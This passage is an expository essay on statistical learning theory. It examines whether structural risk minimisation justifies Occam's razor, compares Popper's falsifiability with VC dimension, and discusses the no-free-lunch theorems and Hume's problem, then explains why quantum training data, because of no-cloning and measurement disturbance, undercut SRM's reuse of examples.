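When two classifiers make the same number of training errors, SRM chooses the one from the class of lower capacity. Many textbooks connect this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. According to Sterkenburg, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two reasons for following it. Simplicity may be desirable in itself, or simpler classifiers may tend to make fewer errors on new cases. Domingos disputed the second reason, which SRM seems to support.

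The argument from SRM to Occam's razor has four steps:

1. If a class has low capacity for the number of examples, the training errors of all its classifiers are probably close to their expected risks.
2. So if a classifier from such a class fits the training data well, it probably has a low expected risk.
3. A classifier with the same training error from a class of higher capacity has a weaker guarantee.
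4. So, at equal fit, we should prefer the simpler classifier.

The VC inequality proves step 1, and step 3 follows from the penalty formula. Steps 2 and 4 need something more.

### From the guarantee to a particular classifier

Step 2 takes a probability that holds before the sample is drawn and applies it to a sample that has already been drawn. With 1,000 coin-flippers, each with a true risk of 0.5, and 100 examples, the union bound guarantees that every training error is within 0.230 of the true risk in at least 95% of samples. About once in 3,500 samples, some coin-flipper makes 25 errors or fewer. The bound then puts its risk at 0.48 at most, which is certainly wrong. The 95% guarantee is still correct for repeated samples, but it is not the probability that the bound holds for this one.

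Sterkenburg mentions two ways to close the gap, both from classical statistics. On Ronald Fisher's reasoning, either the training error is close to the risk or something exceptional has happened, and we may dismiss the exceptional case. On Jerzy Neyman's, a policy of trusting such bounds will go wrong only a small fraction of the time. Fisher's reasoning fails for anyone who knows that the candidates are coin-flippers, so step 2 also assumes that the user doesn't know this.

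### Two structures that disagree

Step 4 treats the low capacity of a class as if it were a property of each classifier in it. But the same classifier belongs to many classes, and the user decides which of them go into the structure.

Suppose each input has two positive features, x₁ and x₂. One classifier, the line, predicts "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > 1, and another, the circle, predicts "yes" when x₁² + x₂² > 1. Each misclassifies 100 of the 1,000 training examples, and no other quadratic rule misclassifies fewer.

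Structure A starts with the linear rules, which have VC dimension 3, and continues with all quadratic rules, which have VC dimension 6. Structure B starts with the rules that answer "yes" when w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + b is positive, and continues with the same quadratic rules. Its first class also has VC dimension 3, because its members are linear rules in the squares of the features. The line is in the first class of A but only the second class of B, and the circle is the other way round. With a total failure probability of 0.05, shared equally, Vapnik's formula gives these guaranteed risks:

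| | Line | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Structure A | 0.262 | 0.311 |
| Structure B | 0.311 | 0.262 |

SRM selects the line under A and the circle under B, although the data, the training errors and the true risks are the same. Both sets of bounds are valid, provided the user chose the structure before seeing the data. A user with no prior preference between lines and circles could include both small classes and split the failure probability three ways. Both guaranteed risks would then be 0.263, and SRM would not favour either.

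Whether a line is simpler than a circle depends on how the features are recorded. Someone who had recorded the squares of the features instead would have the same information, but would see the circle as a straight line and the line as a curve. Description length has the same problem, since a classifier with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. Sterkenburg concludes that SRM cannot support absolute advice such as always preferring linear to quadratic rules when both fit the data equally well.

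### Small classes of complicated classifiers

A class can also have low capacity when every classifier in it is complicated. With 1,000 examples, the union bound gives a margin of 0.073 for any 1,000 programs chosen in advance, whether they are the shortest programs or each a million characters long. Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978. He had derived a link between the simplicity of hypotheses and their credibility but, as Sterkenburg reports, added that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", because any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later made the point with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects small classes of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

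A short note, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, gives another version. It numbers all programs and, for n examples, considers only those whose number is a prime no larger than n. There are about n/ln n of these. The probability that at least one of them fits all n examples despite having an error rate of q or more is therefore at most about

(n / ln n)(1 − q)ⁿ

which goes to zero as n grows. Most of these programs have very large numbers and so must be long, but the proof uses only how many there are. A random set of the same density would do equally well.

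Only a limited number of classifiers can have short descriptions in any given language, so a class of classifiers with short descriptions must be small. The argument for Occam's razor needs the reverse, that classifiers in a small class have short descriptions, and this is not true in general.

### A reliable estimate of a bad classifier

Even if we grant that the classifiers in a small class are simple, the theory shows only that their training errors are reliable estimates of their risk. A class containing just the rule "always yes" has the smallest possible capacity. If that rule makes 400 errors on 1,000 examples, its risk is probably between 0.357 and 0.443, so the training error is a good estimate of the risk even though the classifier is poor.

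The difficulty remains even when the training errors are equal, because step 3 compares upper bounds on the risks rather than the risks themselves. Under structure A, the line could have a risk of 0.20 and the circle 0.10 without violating either bound. Preferring the line means preferring the better worst case, which is reasonable for a cautious user but does not show that the line is likely to be more accurate.

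Domingos made a similar criticism of the whole argument. In a passage Sterkenburg quotes, Domingos says that the theorems apply when we choose a small set of hypotheses before looking at the data and "by good fortune" one of them fits. The theorems provide no method for choosing a set that will contain a hypothesis that fits.

Domingos also proposed an alternative in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, which calculates the expected error of a hypothesis from the search that led to it. The same hypothesis can therefore have different expected errors depending on how a program found it. Two versions of this method significantly improved the accuracy of a program that learns rules. The coin-flipper example supports the idea, since a low training error means much less after a search through 1,000 candidates than it does for a classifier fixed in advance, regardless of how simple the classifiers are.

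### Reliability and the means-ends defence

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni use statistical learning theory to give an account of good induction that does not rely on simplicity. They treat the problem of induction as partly a question of reliability, which they measure by a method's expected percentage of errors. As Sterkenburg notes, they describe SRM as trading fit against "something else", and regard VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity. Their example is the sine rules, which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Vapnik went further and called Occam's razor misleading, because he took it to recommend the fewest parameters, which the theory does not support.

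In a 2008 review, Kevin Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson criticised the book for mentioning only universal consistency as SRM's guarantee. The complaint is fair, since consistency is a weak property. The guaranteed risk and the oracle inequality are stronger because they apply to the sample the user has.

Sterkenburg bases his defence of Occam's razor on these stronger guarantees. He argues that capacity is a natural notion of simplicity for classes, since a class of low capacity fits fewer patterns, but he does not claim that it measures the simplicity of individual classifiers. His first premise is that one must trade fit for simplicity to have SRM's guarantees for a complex set of classifiers, and his second is that one should aim to have those guarantees. This is a means-ends argument, in which he recommends simplicity as a means to accurate prediction without assuming that the truth is simple.

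The mathematics does not fully prove the premise that one must trade fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg's theorem shows that ERM cannot replace SRM when the VC dimension is infinite, but it does not rule out every other method, and he grants that cross-validation might be an exception.

The guarantees may also not be worth having, because their strength depends on where in the structure the good classifiers are. Sterkenburg discusses a 2022 paper by Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, which compares SRM on a simple and a complex class with ERM on the two combined. Their bound favours SRM when the truth lies in the simple class and ERM when it lies in the complex one. The philosopher John Norton draws the stronger conclusion from such cases that talk of simplicity stands in for background facts about the subject, and that an ordering of hypotheses is good only if it matches those facts.

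Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. In one of his examples, a structure has 100 nested classes and class k has VC dimension k. Leaving out constants, the error term for ERM over the largest class is

√( (100 − ln δ) / n )

and the term for SRM, when the best classifier is in class k, is

√( (k + ln 100 − ln δ) / n )

Since ln 100 is about 4.6, SRM has the better guarantee for each of the first 95 classes. With δ = 0.05, its error term is 44% smaller for class 25 and only 2% larger for class 100. Sterkenburg cites Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy is "clever" or "stupid" rather than true or false. On this view, one can sensibly bet on the early classes without believing that one of them contains the truth.

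A user who bets on the wrong structure may be left with a useless guarantee. Sterkenburg answers that the user can usually tell from the result, because SRM will return either a high training error or a classifier from a late class, and can then try another structure. But a second attempt requires fresh examples, unless the user ​chose the second structure and reserved a share of the failure probability for it at the start.

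The defence supports ordering the classes in advance and requiring the later, larger ones to fit the data better. It gives no reason to expect the simpler of two given classifiers to be more accurate, a claim Domingos rejected. The defence also applies only to prediction. Kelly objects that Occam's razor should help scientists find true theories, and that arguments about overfitting depend on noise in the data. Sterkenburg accepts these limits, and notes that philosophers generally agree that statistical model selection does not explain why we should prefer Copernicus's astronomy to Ptolemy's.

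### Popper and falsifiability

Vapnik compared capacity with Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability. Popper held that a scientific theory must risk refutation, and he equated a theory's simplicity with how easily evidence could refute it. A class that shatters every sample can fit any labels, so no data could count against it. A class of low VC dimension can fit only a small fraction of the possible labelings of a large sample, so its success on such a sample is informative.

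Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compared Popper's dimension of a theory with the VC dimension and found that they differ. Popper defined the dimension of a theory as the largest number d such that no d observations can refute it. Popper's dimension is therefore one less than the size of the smallest set that the class fails to shatter, whereas the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that it shatters.

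A theory might say that a linear rule can tell men from women by weight, height and waist size. With three features, the VC dimension is 4. But three people are enough to refute the theory if their measurements lie on a straight line and the middle person's sex differs from that of the other two, for example a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The Popper dimension is therefore 2 and stays at 2 as features are added, while the VC dimension keeps rising.

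Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper may have been imprecise. If measurements are never exact, nobody can observe three points exactly on a line, and the two dimensions agree for linear rules. But Popper also said that the theory that planets move in ellipses has dimension five. Three points on a line would refute that theory, so its dimension is two by his own definition.

They also criticise him for calling sine curves simple, on the grounds that sine rules shatter any finite set of distinct points. That claim is mistaken, because sine rules shatter some sets of every size but not all sets. For example, no rule of the form "yes when sin(ωx) is positive" can label the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 "yes, yes, no, yes". The first two labels require ω, ignoring whole turns, to be between 0 and π/2. The third then requires ω to be at least π/3, but the fourth requires it to be below π/4. Four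 observations can therefore refute the class, so its Popper dimension is at most 3 even though its VC dimension is infinite.

A more charitable explanation is that Popper had a different activity in mind. His scientist looks for the observation most likely to refute a theory, so the easiest refutation is what counts. SRM uses a random sample to predict further cases from the same source. Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, also suggest this explanation. It also accounts for another disagreement. Applying a theory to a wider range of cases makes it easier to refute in Popper's sense, but it can raise the VC dimension and never lower it, since there are more points to shatter.

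Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable, and in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he did not say how far we can trust the predictions of a well-tested theory. Yet we trust astronomers' predictions of the next eclipse. Corfield and colleagues suggest that statistical learning theory could fill this gap by showing that a theory is probably accurate, which does not require it to be probably true. The suggestion is attractive, but it works only where the new cases resemble a random sample from the same source as the tests.

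### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to threaten any claim that one learning method is better than another. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original versions in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Whatever it predicts, it is completely right under one of the four possible answers, half right under two and completely wrong under one. If all four are equally likely, every method has an average error of one half on the unseen kinds.

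Wolpert concluded that all learning methods are equivalent on average. The conclusion depends on giving every labelling the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the training examples carry no information about the labels of unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert gave no good reason for this assumption. They defend a weaker theorem that does not need it: every method that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another method does well.

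This is consistent with SRM's guarantee, which compares SRM's choice with the best classifier in each class, and all of these may be poor. Suppose the inputs come from 20,000 equally likely points with randomly chosen labels, and we have 10,000 examples. A class of VC dimension 100, fixed in advance, almost certainly contains no classifier with a risk below 0.37. Twice the penalty is about 0.5, so for this class the oracle inequality guarantees only that the risk is at most about 0.87, which is true but useless. A structure whose first class happened to contain the true labelling would succeed here and fail on other labellings.

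The theorem implies that if every labelling is equally likely and there are many possible inputs, ERM and its opposite, which picks the classifier with the most training errors, both have an average risk of almost exactly one half. Yet for a class of 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, ERM's risk is on average within 0.019 of the lowest in the class, and its opposite's is within 0.019 of the highest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that both statements can be true only if the best and worst classifiers in the class also have risks close to one half on average. The two methods are therefore equally good only when no classifier in the class does much better than guessing.

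Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly argue that many learning rules take two inputs, the data and a model. The model is a class for ERM, a structure with its weights for SRM, and a list of methods to compare for cross-validation. Once the user has supplied the model, the rule depends only on the data, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies and the rule must fail on some problems. The theorem does not show that the general rule is arbitrary. For any class that is small enough for the data, ERM comes close to the best classifier in it, while a rule that maximises training error comes close to the worst. They call this a model-relative justification.

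The distinction works well for SRM, which requires the user to state the structure. It is harder to apply to large neural networks, where the network and the training procedure together determine which classifiers are preferred, and nobody writes this preference down beforehand.

### Hume's problem and the independence assumption

A justification that is relative to a model does not explain why anyone should trust the model. David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. Reasoning from observed to unobserved cases assumes that nature is uniform. Logic cannot prove this, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction, and arguing from experience that nature will stay uniform because it always has been assumes the conclusion.

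The assumption that examples are independent draws from a single distribution is a strong kind of uniformity assumption. Hoeffding's inequality follows from it by deduction. The assumption also explains why it is sensible to expect a classifier that has done well to keep doing well, rather than to start doing badly.

However, the assumption does not guarantee successful learning. The 20,000 randomly labelled points satisfy it, yet no method can reliably predict the unseen labels. Success also requires a structure in which some early class contains a good classifier. This requirement is less troubling than Hume's because the user can test the chosen classifier's accuracy on fresh examples, even if the structure was a guess.

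We cannot check in this way whether the independence assumption will hold in the future. Past examples can reveal some violations, such as a trend over time, but any sample is compatible with the distribution changing tomorrow. Evidence that the distribution has been stable so far supports its continued stability only by induction, which Hume questioned.

Some philosophers answer that Hume was wrong to look for a single principle behind all induction. Elliott Sober argues that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, it does not follow that they all need the same one. An engineer who trains a classifier on handwritten digits relies on facts about handwriting and about how the images were collected, and does not need a general principle about nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this view much closer to how people actually inquire, but they do not think it defeats the sceptic.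 Each local assumption needs its own support, usually from earlier inductions with their own assumptions. Tracing these back soon leads to beliefs that no learning algorithm produced, and Hume's problem still applies to those beliefs.

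## Why these procedures need classical access to the training data

Testing a single classifier, chosen in advance, uses each example only once. Once we have recorded whether the classifier labels an example correctly, we don't need that example again, so Hoeffding's inequality would still hold if scoring destroyed the example. Almost every other procedure described so far uses the same example many times.

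SRM scores many classifiers on the same examples, cross-validation uses each example for both training and testing, and the penalties based on flipped labels refit on the same inputs. For a choice among three classes, the counts are:

| Procedure | Uses of each example |
|---|---|
| Testing one fixed classifier | 1 evaluation |
| Held-out selection | 3 training runs, or 3 evaluations if held out |
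| SRM | 3 training runs, each comparing many classifiers |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 27 training runs, 3 tests and a final training run |
| Random-label penalty, 20 repeats | 63 training runs |

With ordinary data, this reuse costs nothing but computing time. It is possible because the learner has classical access to the examples.

### The parts of classical access

Classical access means that a classifier can read an example without changing it, anyone can copy the example without already knowing what it contains, and any number of classifiers can evaluate it without affecting one another's answers.

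A learner can evaluate any number of classifiers on the same example if it can either read the example without changing it or copy it. In the first case, one copy is enough for every classifier. In the second, the learner can make a copy for each classifier, even if reading destroys the copy.

SRM depends heavily on unlimited evaluation, because its classes can be infinite and a training program usually uses the errors of one classifier to choose the next. As long as reading the examples leaves them unchanged, SRM does not need copies, and neither does cross-validation when the folds run one after another. A programmer who runs ten folds on ten computers, however, copies the data to each. The random-label penalty needs the inputs to remain unchanged after the first training run, so that it can pair them with new labels. The nearest-neighbour method needs access even after training, because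 it compares every new input with the stored examples.

### A data stream that passes once

These procedures still largely work even when the examples arrive one at a time and the learner sees each only once and cannot store it.

For the 1,000 coin-flippers and their 100 training examples, the learner keeps an error counter for each classifier. It tests every classifier on each example as it arrives and adds one to the counter of each classifier that gets it wrong. After the last example, the counters hold exactly the training errors that ERM would have computed from stored data. SRM over a finite list of classifiers needs only these counts and the penalties.

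Ten-fold cross-validation over such a list also takes one pass. The learner assigns each example to a fold and counts each classifier's errors in each fold, using 10,000 counters in all. To find a classifier's training error with the third fold held out, the learner subtracts the classifier's errors in that fold from its total errors and divides by the number of examples in the other nine folds. For 20 repeats of the random-label penalty, the learner tosses 20 coins for each example and keeps 20,000 more counters.

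The learner cannot go back and test a classifier on examples that passed before it considered that classifier. This is a restriction for infinite classes and for training methods that make many passes over the data. But it comes from a shortage of memory, and a large enough disk removes it. Seeing each example only once is therefore not an obstacle in itself, provided that the learner can test every candidate on the example when it sees it.

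### States, measurement and copying

With quantum training data, using the data once may not be enough to evaluate every candidate. *Universal algorithms for quantum data learning* (Fanizza, Skotiniotis and colleagues, 2022) describes such data as a collection of particles that the learner holds without knowing their states, produced by a process the learner does not control. *A Theoretical Framework for Learning from Quantum Data* (Heidari, Padakandla and Szpankowski, 2021) gives the example of a device that emits photons, each with a label such as "red" or "blue". The learner receives some labelled photons and must predict the labels of later ones. A classifier for such inputs is a measurement whose outcome is the predicted label.

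A few rules of quantum mechanics are enough to show the difficulty. Dunjko and Briegel (2017), in *Machine learning & artificial intelligence in the quantum domain*, list the basic postulates, which are simplest for a single qubit, such as the spin of an electron. The state of a qubit is a pair of numbers (a, b) whose squares add up to 1. (The numbers can be complex, but real ones are enough here.) Four states matter for the example below:

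| State | Numbers |
|---|---|
| up along z | (1, 0) |
| down along z | (0, 1) |
| plus along x | (1, 1)/√2 |
| minus along x | (1, −1)/√2 |

A measurement along z has the outcomes "up" and "down", and one along x has "plus" and "minus". We find the probability of an outcome by multiplying each number in the qubit's state by the corresponding number in the outcome's state, adding the two products and squaring the sum. The measurement leaves the qubit in the outcome's state.

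Measuring a qubit in the plus state along x gives "plus" with probability 1 and leaves its state unchanged. Measuring it along z instead gives "up" or "down" with probability 1/2 each and leaves the qubit in the corresponding state. It is then impossible to tell from the qubit whether it started in plus or minus, and a later measurement along x gives "plus" or "minus" with probability 1/2 each.

Copying the qubit first would avoid the problem, but the 1982 no-cloning theorem rules this out for unknown states. This is because quantum processes are linear, so the effect of a process on a combination of states is the same combination of its effects on each state. A device that copies both up and down correctly would therefore turn the plus state, which is an equal combination of up and down, into an equal combination of "both up" and "both down". Two copies of plus would be an equal combination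 of four possibilities, including "one up, one down", so the device fails to copy plus.

It still works on up and down, because a measurement along z distinguishes these two states with certainty and leaves them unchanged. States that can be distinguished this way behave like ordinary data. Heidari and colleagues prove that classical learning is the special case of their framework in which every pair of different input states is perfectly distinguishable.

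Quantum mechanics prevents a learner from copying an unknown state and from identifying it without changing it. These limits are connected. A learner who could copy the state could measure the copies and leave the original untouched, and one who could identify the state without changing it could prepare any number of copies. Either ability would therefore allow unlimited evaluation.

### One qubit and two classifiers

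Suppose each input is a qubit in the plus or minus state, with equal probability, and its label is the name of that state. There are two classifiers. The x classifier measures along x and reports the outcome, so its expected risk is zero. The z classifier measures along z and answers "plus" for up and "minus" for down. It is right half the time for either input, so its expected risk is 1/2.

With 100 labelled qubits, the average number of errors depends on the order in which the learner scores the two classifiers:

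| Procedure | x classifier | z classifier |
|---|---|---|
| x classifier first, then z | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| z classifier first, then x | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| each on its own half | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

If the z classifier is tested first, the perfect classifier appears no better than guessing. The two error counts are then independent and have the same distribution, so about 47% of the time the z classifier makes strictly fewer errors and ERM would choose it.

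More data does not help. With a million qubits, the x classifier still appears to be wrong half the time, and the estimate looks even more reliable. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, because the x classifier has a risk of 1/2 on qubits already measured along z. But the z measurements changed the distribution of inputs, so the learner is estimating the wrong risk.

With the data stream, a learner could test 1,000 coin-flippers on each passing example because testing one did not change the example for the next. Testing a classifier on qubits can change their state, so two classifiers are enough to cause a failure.

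Empirical risk also means something different for quantum data. With ordinary data, a fixed classifier has one definite training error on a fixed sample. Heidari and colleagues note that with quantum data, the measured loss is random even when the classifier and the sample are fixed. If the learner could restore the same 100 qubits and score the z classifier again, it might count 46 errors one time and 53 the next.

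Giving each classifier its own share of the qubits fixes the example, as the last row of the table shows. But *New Bounds on Quantum Sample Complexity of Measurement Classes* (2024) points out that with fresh samples for each classifier, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of classifiers rather than to its logarithm. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, each classifier would be scored on only ten examples.

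### When learning splits into training and testing

Monràs, Sentís and Wittek (2016), in *Inductive supervised quantum learning*, found that classical access also underlies the division of learning into a training phase and a testing phase, which is more basic than SRM. They start with a very general learner that takes the training set and n test cases together and outputs n labels. They call the learner inductive if the label it gives to each test case does not depend on the other test cases. This is a non-signalling condition, because if it failed, one person could send a message to another by changing one test case to affect the label of a different one.

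The definition does not mention a classifier. For ordinary data, however, they prove a lemma that every inductive learner has the same expected risk as one that works in two phases: it first uses the training set to choose a classifier, then applies that classifier to every test case. The proof has four steps:

1. Shuffle the test cases at random before giving them to the learner, and put the labels back in the original order afterwards. The expected risk is an average over test cases, so this does not change it.
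2. After shuffling, the learner treats every test case in the same way. By the non-signalling condition, the label of a case depends only on the training set and that case. The learner therefore has one rule, possibly random, for labelling a single case.
3. For a given training set, a random rule of this kind is equivalent to picking a classifier at random from a suitable distribution and applying it.
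4. Pick the classifier once and use it for all n cases. The probability of error on each case is the same as before, so the expected risk is too.

For example, suppose a learner draws a training example at random for each test case and repeats its label. If 70% of the training labels and 70% of the true test labels are "yes", the learner will be wrong about 42% of the time. The two-phase version draws one training example and gives its label to every test case. It is wrong 30% of the time if it draws a "yes" and 70% of the time if it draws a "no", which again averages 42%. The lemma preserves this average but not the spread around it.

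The proof uses the same training set n times, because the rule for labelling a single case takes the training set as an input. A learner can reread classical data, but with quantum data it would need a separate copy of the training set for each test case. Monràs and colleagues show that the required operation is not linear in the state of the training set, so no physical process can carry it out.

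A programmable discriminator is an example of such a learner. In its simplest form, it takes two qubits in unknown states as templates, one for each label, and a third qubit that is in one of the two states. It measures all three together and reports which template the third qubit matches. Fanizza and colleagues calculate that the best such device is wrong about 36% of the time, averaged over all pairs of template states. The measurement uses up the templates, so classifying another qubit requires two new ones.

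### The theorem for many test cases

Although the lemma fails for quantum data, Monràs and colleagues prove that its conclusion returns as the number of test cases grows. For any non-signalling quantum learner, there is another that measures the training set first, obtains an ordinary classical outcome g, and then processes each test case separately in a way that depends only on g. The expected risks of the two learners differ by at most about

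κ / n^(1/6)

where κ depends on the dimensions of the training set, the inputs and the outputs, but not on n.

A learner that treats all test cases alike has to share the information in the training set equally among them. Quantum mechanics allows imperfect copies, but their quality falls as their number rises. In the limit of many copies, each contains no more information than a single measurement of the original would give. The learner then loses nothing by making that measurement at the start and using the result, which it can copy freely, for every test case.

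The rate is slow, since halving the bound requires 64 times as many test cases. If κ were 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require a million. In the proof, κ can grow with the dimension of the training set, which at least doubles with every extra qubit, so the theorem describes a limit and gives no useful number for a realistic training set. Monràs and colleagues say that the rate may not be the best possible, because one step of the proof uses a crude inequality. The theorem covers only non-signalling learners, so a learner that uses the test cases to help label one another might do better.

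*Statistical Complexity of Quantum Learning* defines inductive learning by the split between training and testing, and calls a learner transductive if it processes training and test states jointly. A transductive learner needs new copies of the training states for each test input. This remains true if the training states are stored in a quantum memory until the test inputs arrive, because measurement alters the stored states too.

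### The argument about structural risk minimisation

To calculate a guaranteed risk, SRM has to choose a classifier and measure its error on the training set. Monràs and colleagues argue that this approach does not carry over directly to quantum data, because the training set "can only be accessed once". The learner can use it to find the best classifier or to assess a given one, but generally not both. A fully quantum processor that takes in training and test data together would be even less informative, because it outputs only the labels, and it is unclear how to make it assess its own performance.

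Heidari and Szpankowski (2021), in *Quantum State Classification via Quantum Fourier*, write that a learner cannot reuse quantum samples because of no-cloning and the incompatibility of measurements. Caro, Gur and colleagues (2023), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for learning from quantum data*, observe that a classical learner can evaluate the empirical risk of any classifier, whereas training may irreversibly change quantum data.

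Single access to the training data does not by itself show that SRM needs classical access, because a data stream also allows only one access and SRM can still run on it. The argument depends on the claim that choosing a hypothesis conflicts with assessing its risk. The two can conflict in the one-qubit example, but there are several ways around this.

### Holding out some of the particles

If the training examples are independent, measuring one particle does not affect the others. A learner with 10,000 labelled particles can use 8,000 to choose a classifier and the remaining 2,000 to assess it. The margin of error for the chosen classifier is 0.030 with 95% confidence, the same as for ordinary data. Caro and colleagues build this separation into their framework with a test system that the learner does not touch during training.

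Holding out some labelled particles also addresses the worry about a fully quantum processor. The user can hide these particles at random places among the test cases and compare the processor's answers with the known labels. The error rate on these particles estimates the error rate on the whole batch, whatever happens inside the processor.

But holding out particles assesses one classifier, or one processor, while SRM compares many. If three candidates use conflicting measurements, they cannot share the held-out particles, and each gets about 667. The margin that holds for all three together is then 0.060, compared with 0.035 for ordinary data. The learner also can't return the held-out particles to the training set after testing, and cross-validation generally fails because it would need each particle for both training and testing. Holding out particles therefore still gives an estimate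 of the risk, but the learner can no longer use every example both to choose a classifier and to guarantee a bound on its risk, as SRM does.

### Compatible measurements

Some classifiers do not conflict. For sharp measurements, such as those in the one-qubit example, Heidari and colleagues define a set of classifiers as compatible if the operators that represent them commute, so the order of measurement makes no difference. A single measurement can then give the output of every classifier in the set.

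For example, suppose each input consists of ten qubits, and every classifier uses only their spins along z. The learner measures all ten spins of each input once and records ten bits, which then serve as classical training data. If class k contains all the rules that depend only on the first k bits, its VC dimension is 2ᵏ, and SRM can choose among the ten classes with no change to the procedure or the guarantee.

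The drawback is that someone has to choose the measurement before training. In the one-qubit example, measuring every particle along z produces classical data on which SRM works, but no classifier based on those outcomes can beat guessing, so the approximation error is 1/2. Measuring along x would have allowed a perfect classifier. If nobody knows which measurement reveals the useful information, the learner has to compare incompatible ones, which brings back the original difficulty.

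### Measurements with nearly certain outcomes

A measurement whose outcome is certain leaves the state unchanged, and one whose outcome is nearly certain changes it only slightly. Suppose a classifier measures spin along an axis tilted by about 11.5 degrees from x. It agrees with the x classifier 99% of the time. If the learner scores the tilted classifier first, the x classifier gives the wrong answer when exactly one of two 1% events happens, so its apparent risk is

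0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02

This error is small compared with the 0.5 that the z classifier caused, but small disturbances add up. If the learner first scores 20 such classifiers, tilted alternately to either side of x, the apparent risk of the x classifier rises to about 0.40, even though each of the 20 has a true risk of 0.01. SRM also has to score bad classifiers, whose outcomes are often far from certain.

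A learner can reduce the disturbance by extracting less information. SRM requires only the number of errors a classifier makes, not which examples it gets wrong. With 1,000 particles, the learner could measure only whether the z classifier makes more than 300 errors, using one joint measurement that does not record the individual outcomes. The average count is 500, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of 300 or fewer is below 2 in 10³⁴. Because the result is almost certain to be yes, the measurement leaves the particles almost exactly as they were, and the x classifier will still make no errors afterwards.

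This weakens the claim that choosing and assessing generally conflict. Two classifiers can be incompatible on every particle even though rough measurements of their total errors are almost compatible. But a joint measurement on 1,000 particles is much harder than 1,000 separate ones. It also disturbs the sample more when the likely error count is close to the threshold, and the learner does not know in advance when this will happen.

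### States that can be prepared again

No-cloning applies to unknown states, and many uses of quantum machine learning involve states that someone knows how to make. *Statistical Complexity of Quantum Learning* distinguishes three situations:

| What the learner knows | What it can do with a training example |
|---|---|
| A full description of each state | Copy and evaluate it freely on an ordinary computer |
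| How to prepare each state, but no description of it | Make more copies at a cost and measure each one |
| Neither | Use only the single particle it was given |

A common example of known preparation is an image that a quantum circuit turns into a quantum state. The learner can rerun the circuit whenever it needs another copy. In the one-qubit example, two copies of each particle would be enough to score both classifiers correctly on all 100 examples. Each evaluation still uses up a copy, so the learner regains classical access only to the extent that it can prepare more copies.

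If the environment changes slowly compared with the measurements, repeating an experiment may produce a slightly different state each time, depending on unrecorded conditions. The argument of Monràs and colleagues applies fully only when the preparation is unknown or unrepeatable.

### The record between training and testing

Monràs and colleagues propose one more response, based on their theorem. A learner that begins by measuring the training set produces a classical outcome g before it receives any test case. Anyone can read g, copy it and analyse it repeatedly without disturbing anything. They suggest that suitable processing of g could assess the classifier, but they give no method or bound.

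How much the learner can find out from g depends on the measurement. If the learner in the one-qubit example measures all 100 particles along x, g is a list of 100 outcomes that it can compare with the labels. The comparison shows that the x classifier made no errors, so the learner can use the same measurement to choose that classifier and to assess it. In general, a learner that chooses a classifier by counting errors already has the training error of the one it chooses.

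The conflict is sharper for a learner that makes one joint measurement on the whole training set and obtains only the name of a classifier. This may be the best way to find a good classifier, but it gives no count of the classifier's training errors, and the measurement has already changed the particles from which those errors could have been counted. The user can still test the classifier on held-out particles. To get a risk estimate from the training set itself, the designer has to build the estimate into the measurement, which may lead to a worse choice of classifier.

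## Estimating risk when the training data are quantum states

A learner must use its training particles both to choose a classifier and to estimate that classifier's risk. Heidari and colleagues do both by measuring the losses directly. A classifier's empirical risk is then the share of training particles for which its measurement gave the wrong label.

This share is partly random even for a fixed sample, but Hoeffding's inequality accounts for both that randomness and the random draw of the examples. The difficulty arises when the risk of a second classifier must also be estimated.

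### Compatible groups

In the simplest scheme, the learner uses a separate batch of particles for each classifier. If all the classifiers are compatible, they can share a single batch. Otherwise, the learner can sort them into compatible groups and use one batch for each group.

For example, suppose each input has ten qubits, and each of 20 classifiers measures the spin of one qubit along either x or z. The ten x classifiers are compatible with one another, and so are the ten z classifiers, so the learner needs only two batches instead of 20. The grouping depends only on the classifiers, so the learner can choose it before any data arrive. Heidari and colleagues propose an exhaustive search for the best grouping, which would take too long for a large class.

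With m classifiers in g groups, all the estimates are within ε of the expected risks, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

g · (2/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The total number of examples grows only logarithmically with the number of classifiers but is multiplied by the number of groups. The table gives the result for 100 classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Heidari and colleagues use a quantum version of Hoeffding's inequality with a weaker exponent. The ordinary inequality also applies, because the measured losses are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and using it cuts the required number of examples to a quarter.

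| Grouping | Their inequality | Ordinary Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 compatible | 1,659 | 415 |
| Ten groups of ten | 16,590 | 4,150 |
| A separate batch for each | 165,900 | 41,500 |

The paper's own formula for separate batches gives about 73,800 because it leaves out the union bound over the 100 classifiers. These counts are only enough to make every estimate accurate to within 0.1. Choosing a classifier whose risk is within 0.1 of the best requires estimates accurate to within 0.05, which takes four times as many examples.

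### Scoring every classifier on one record

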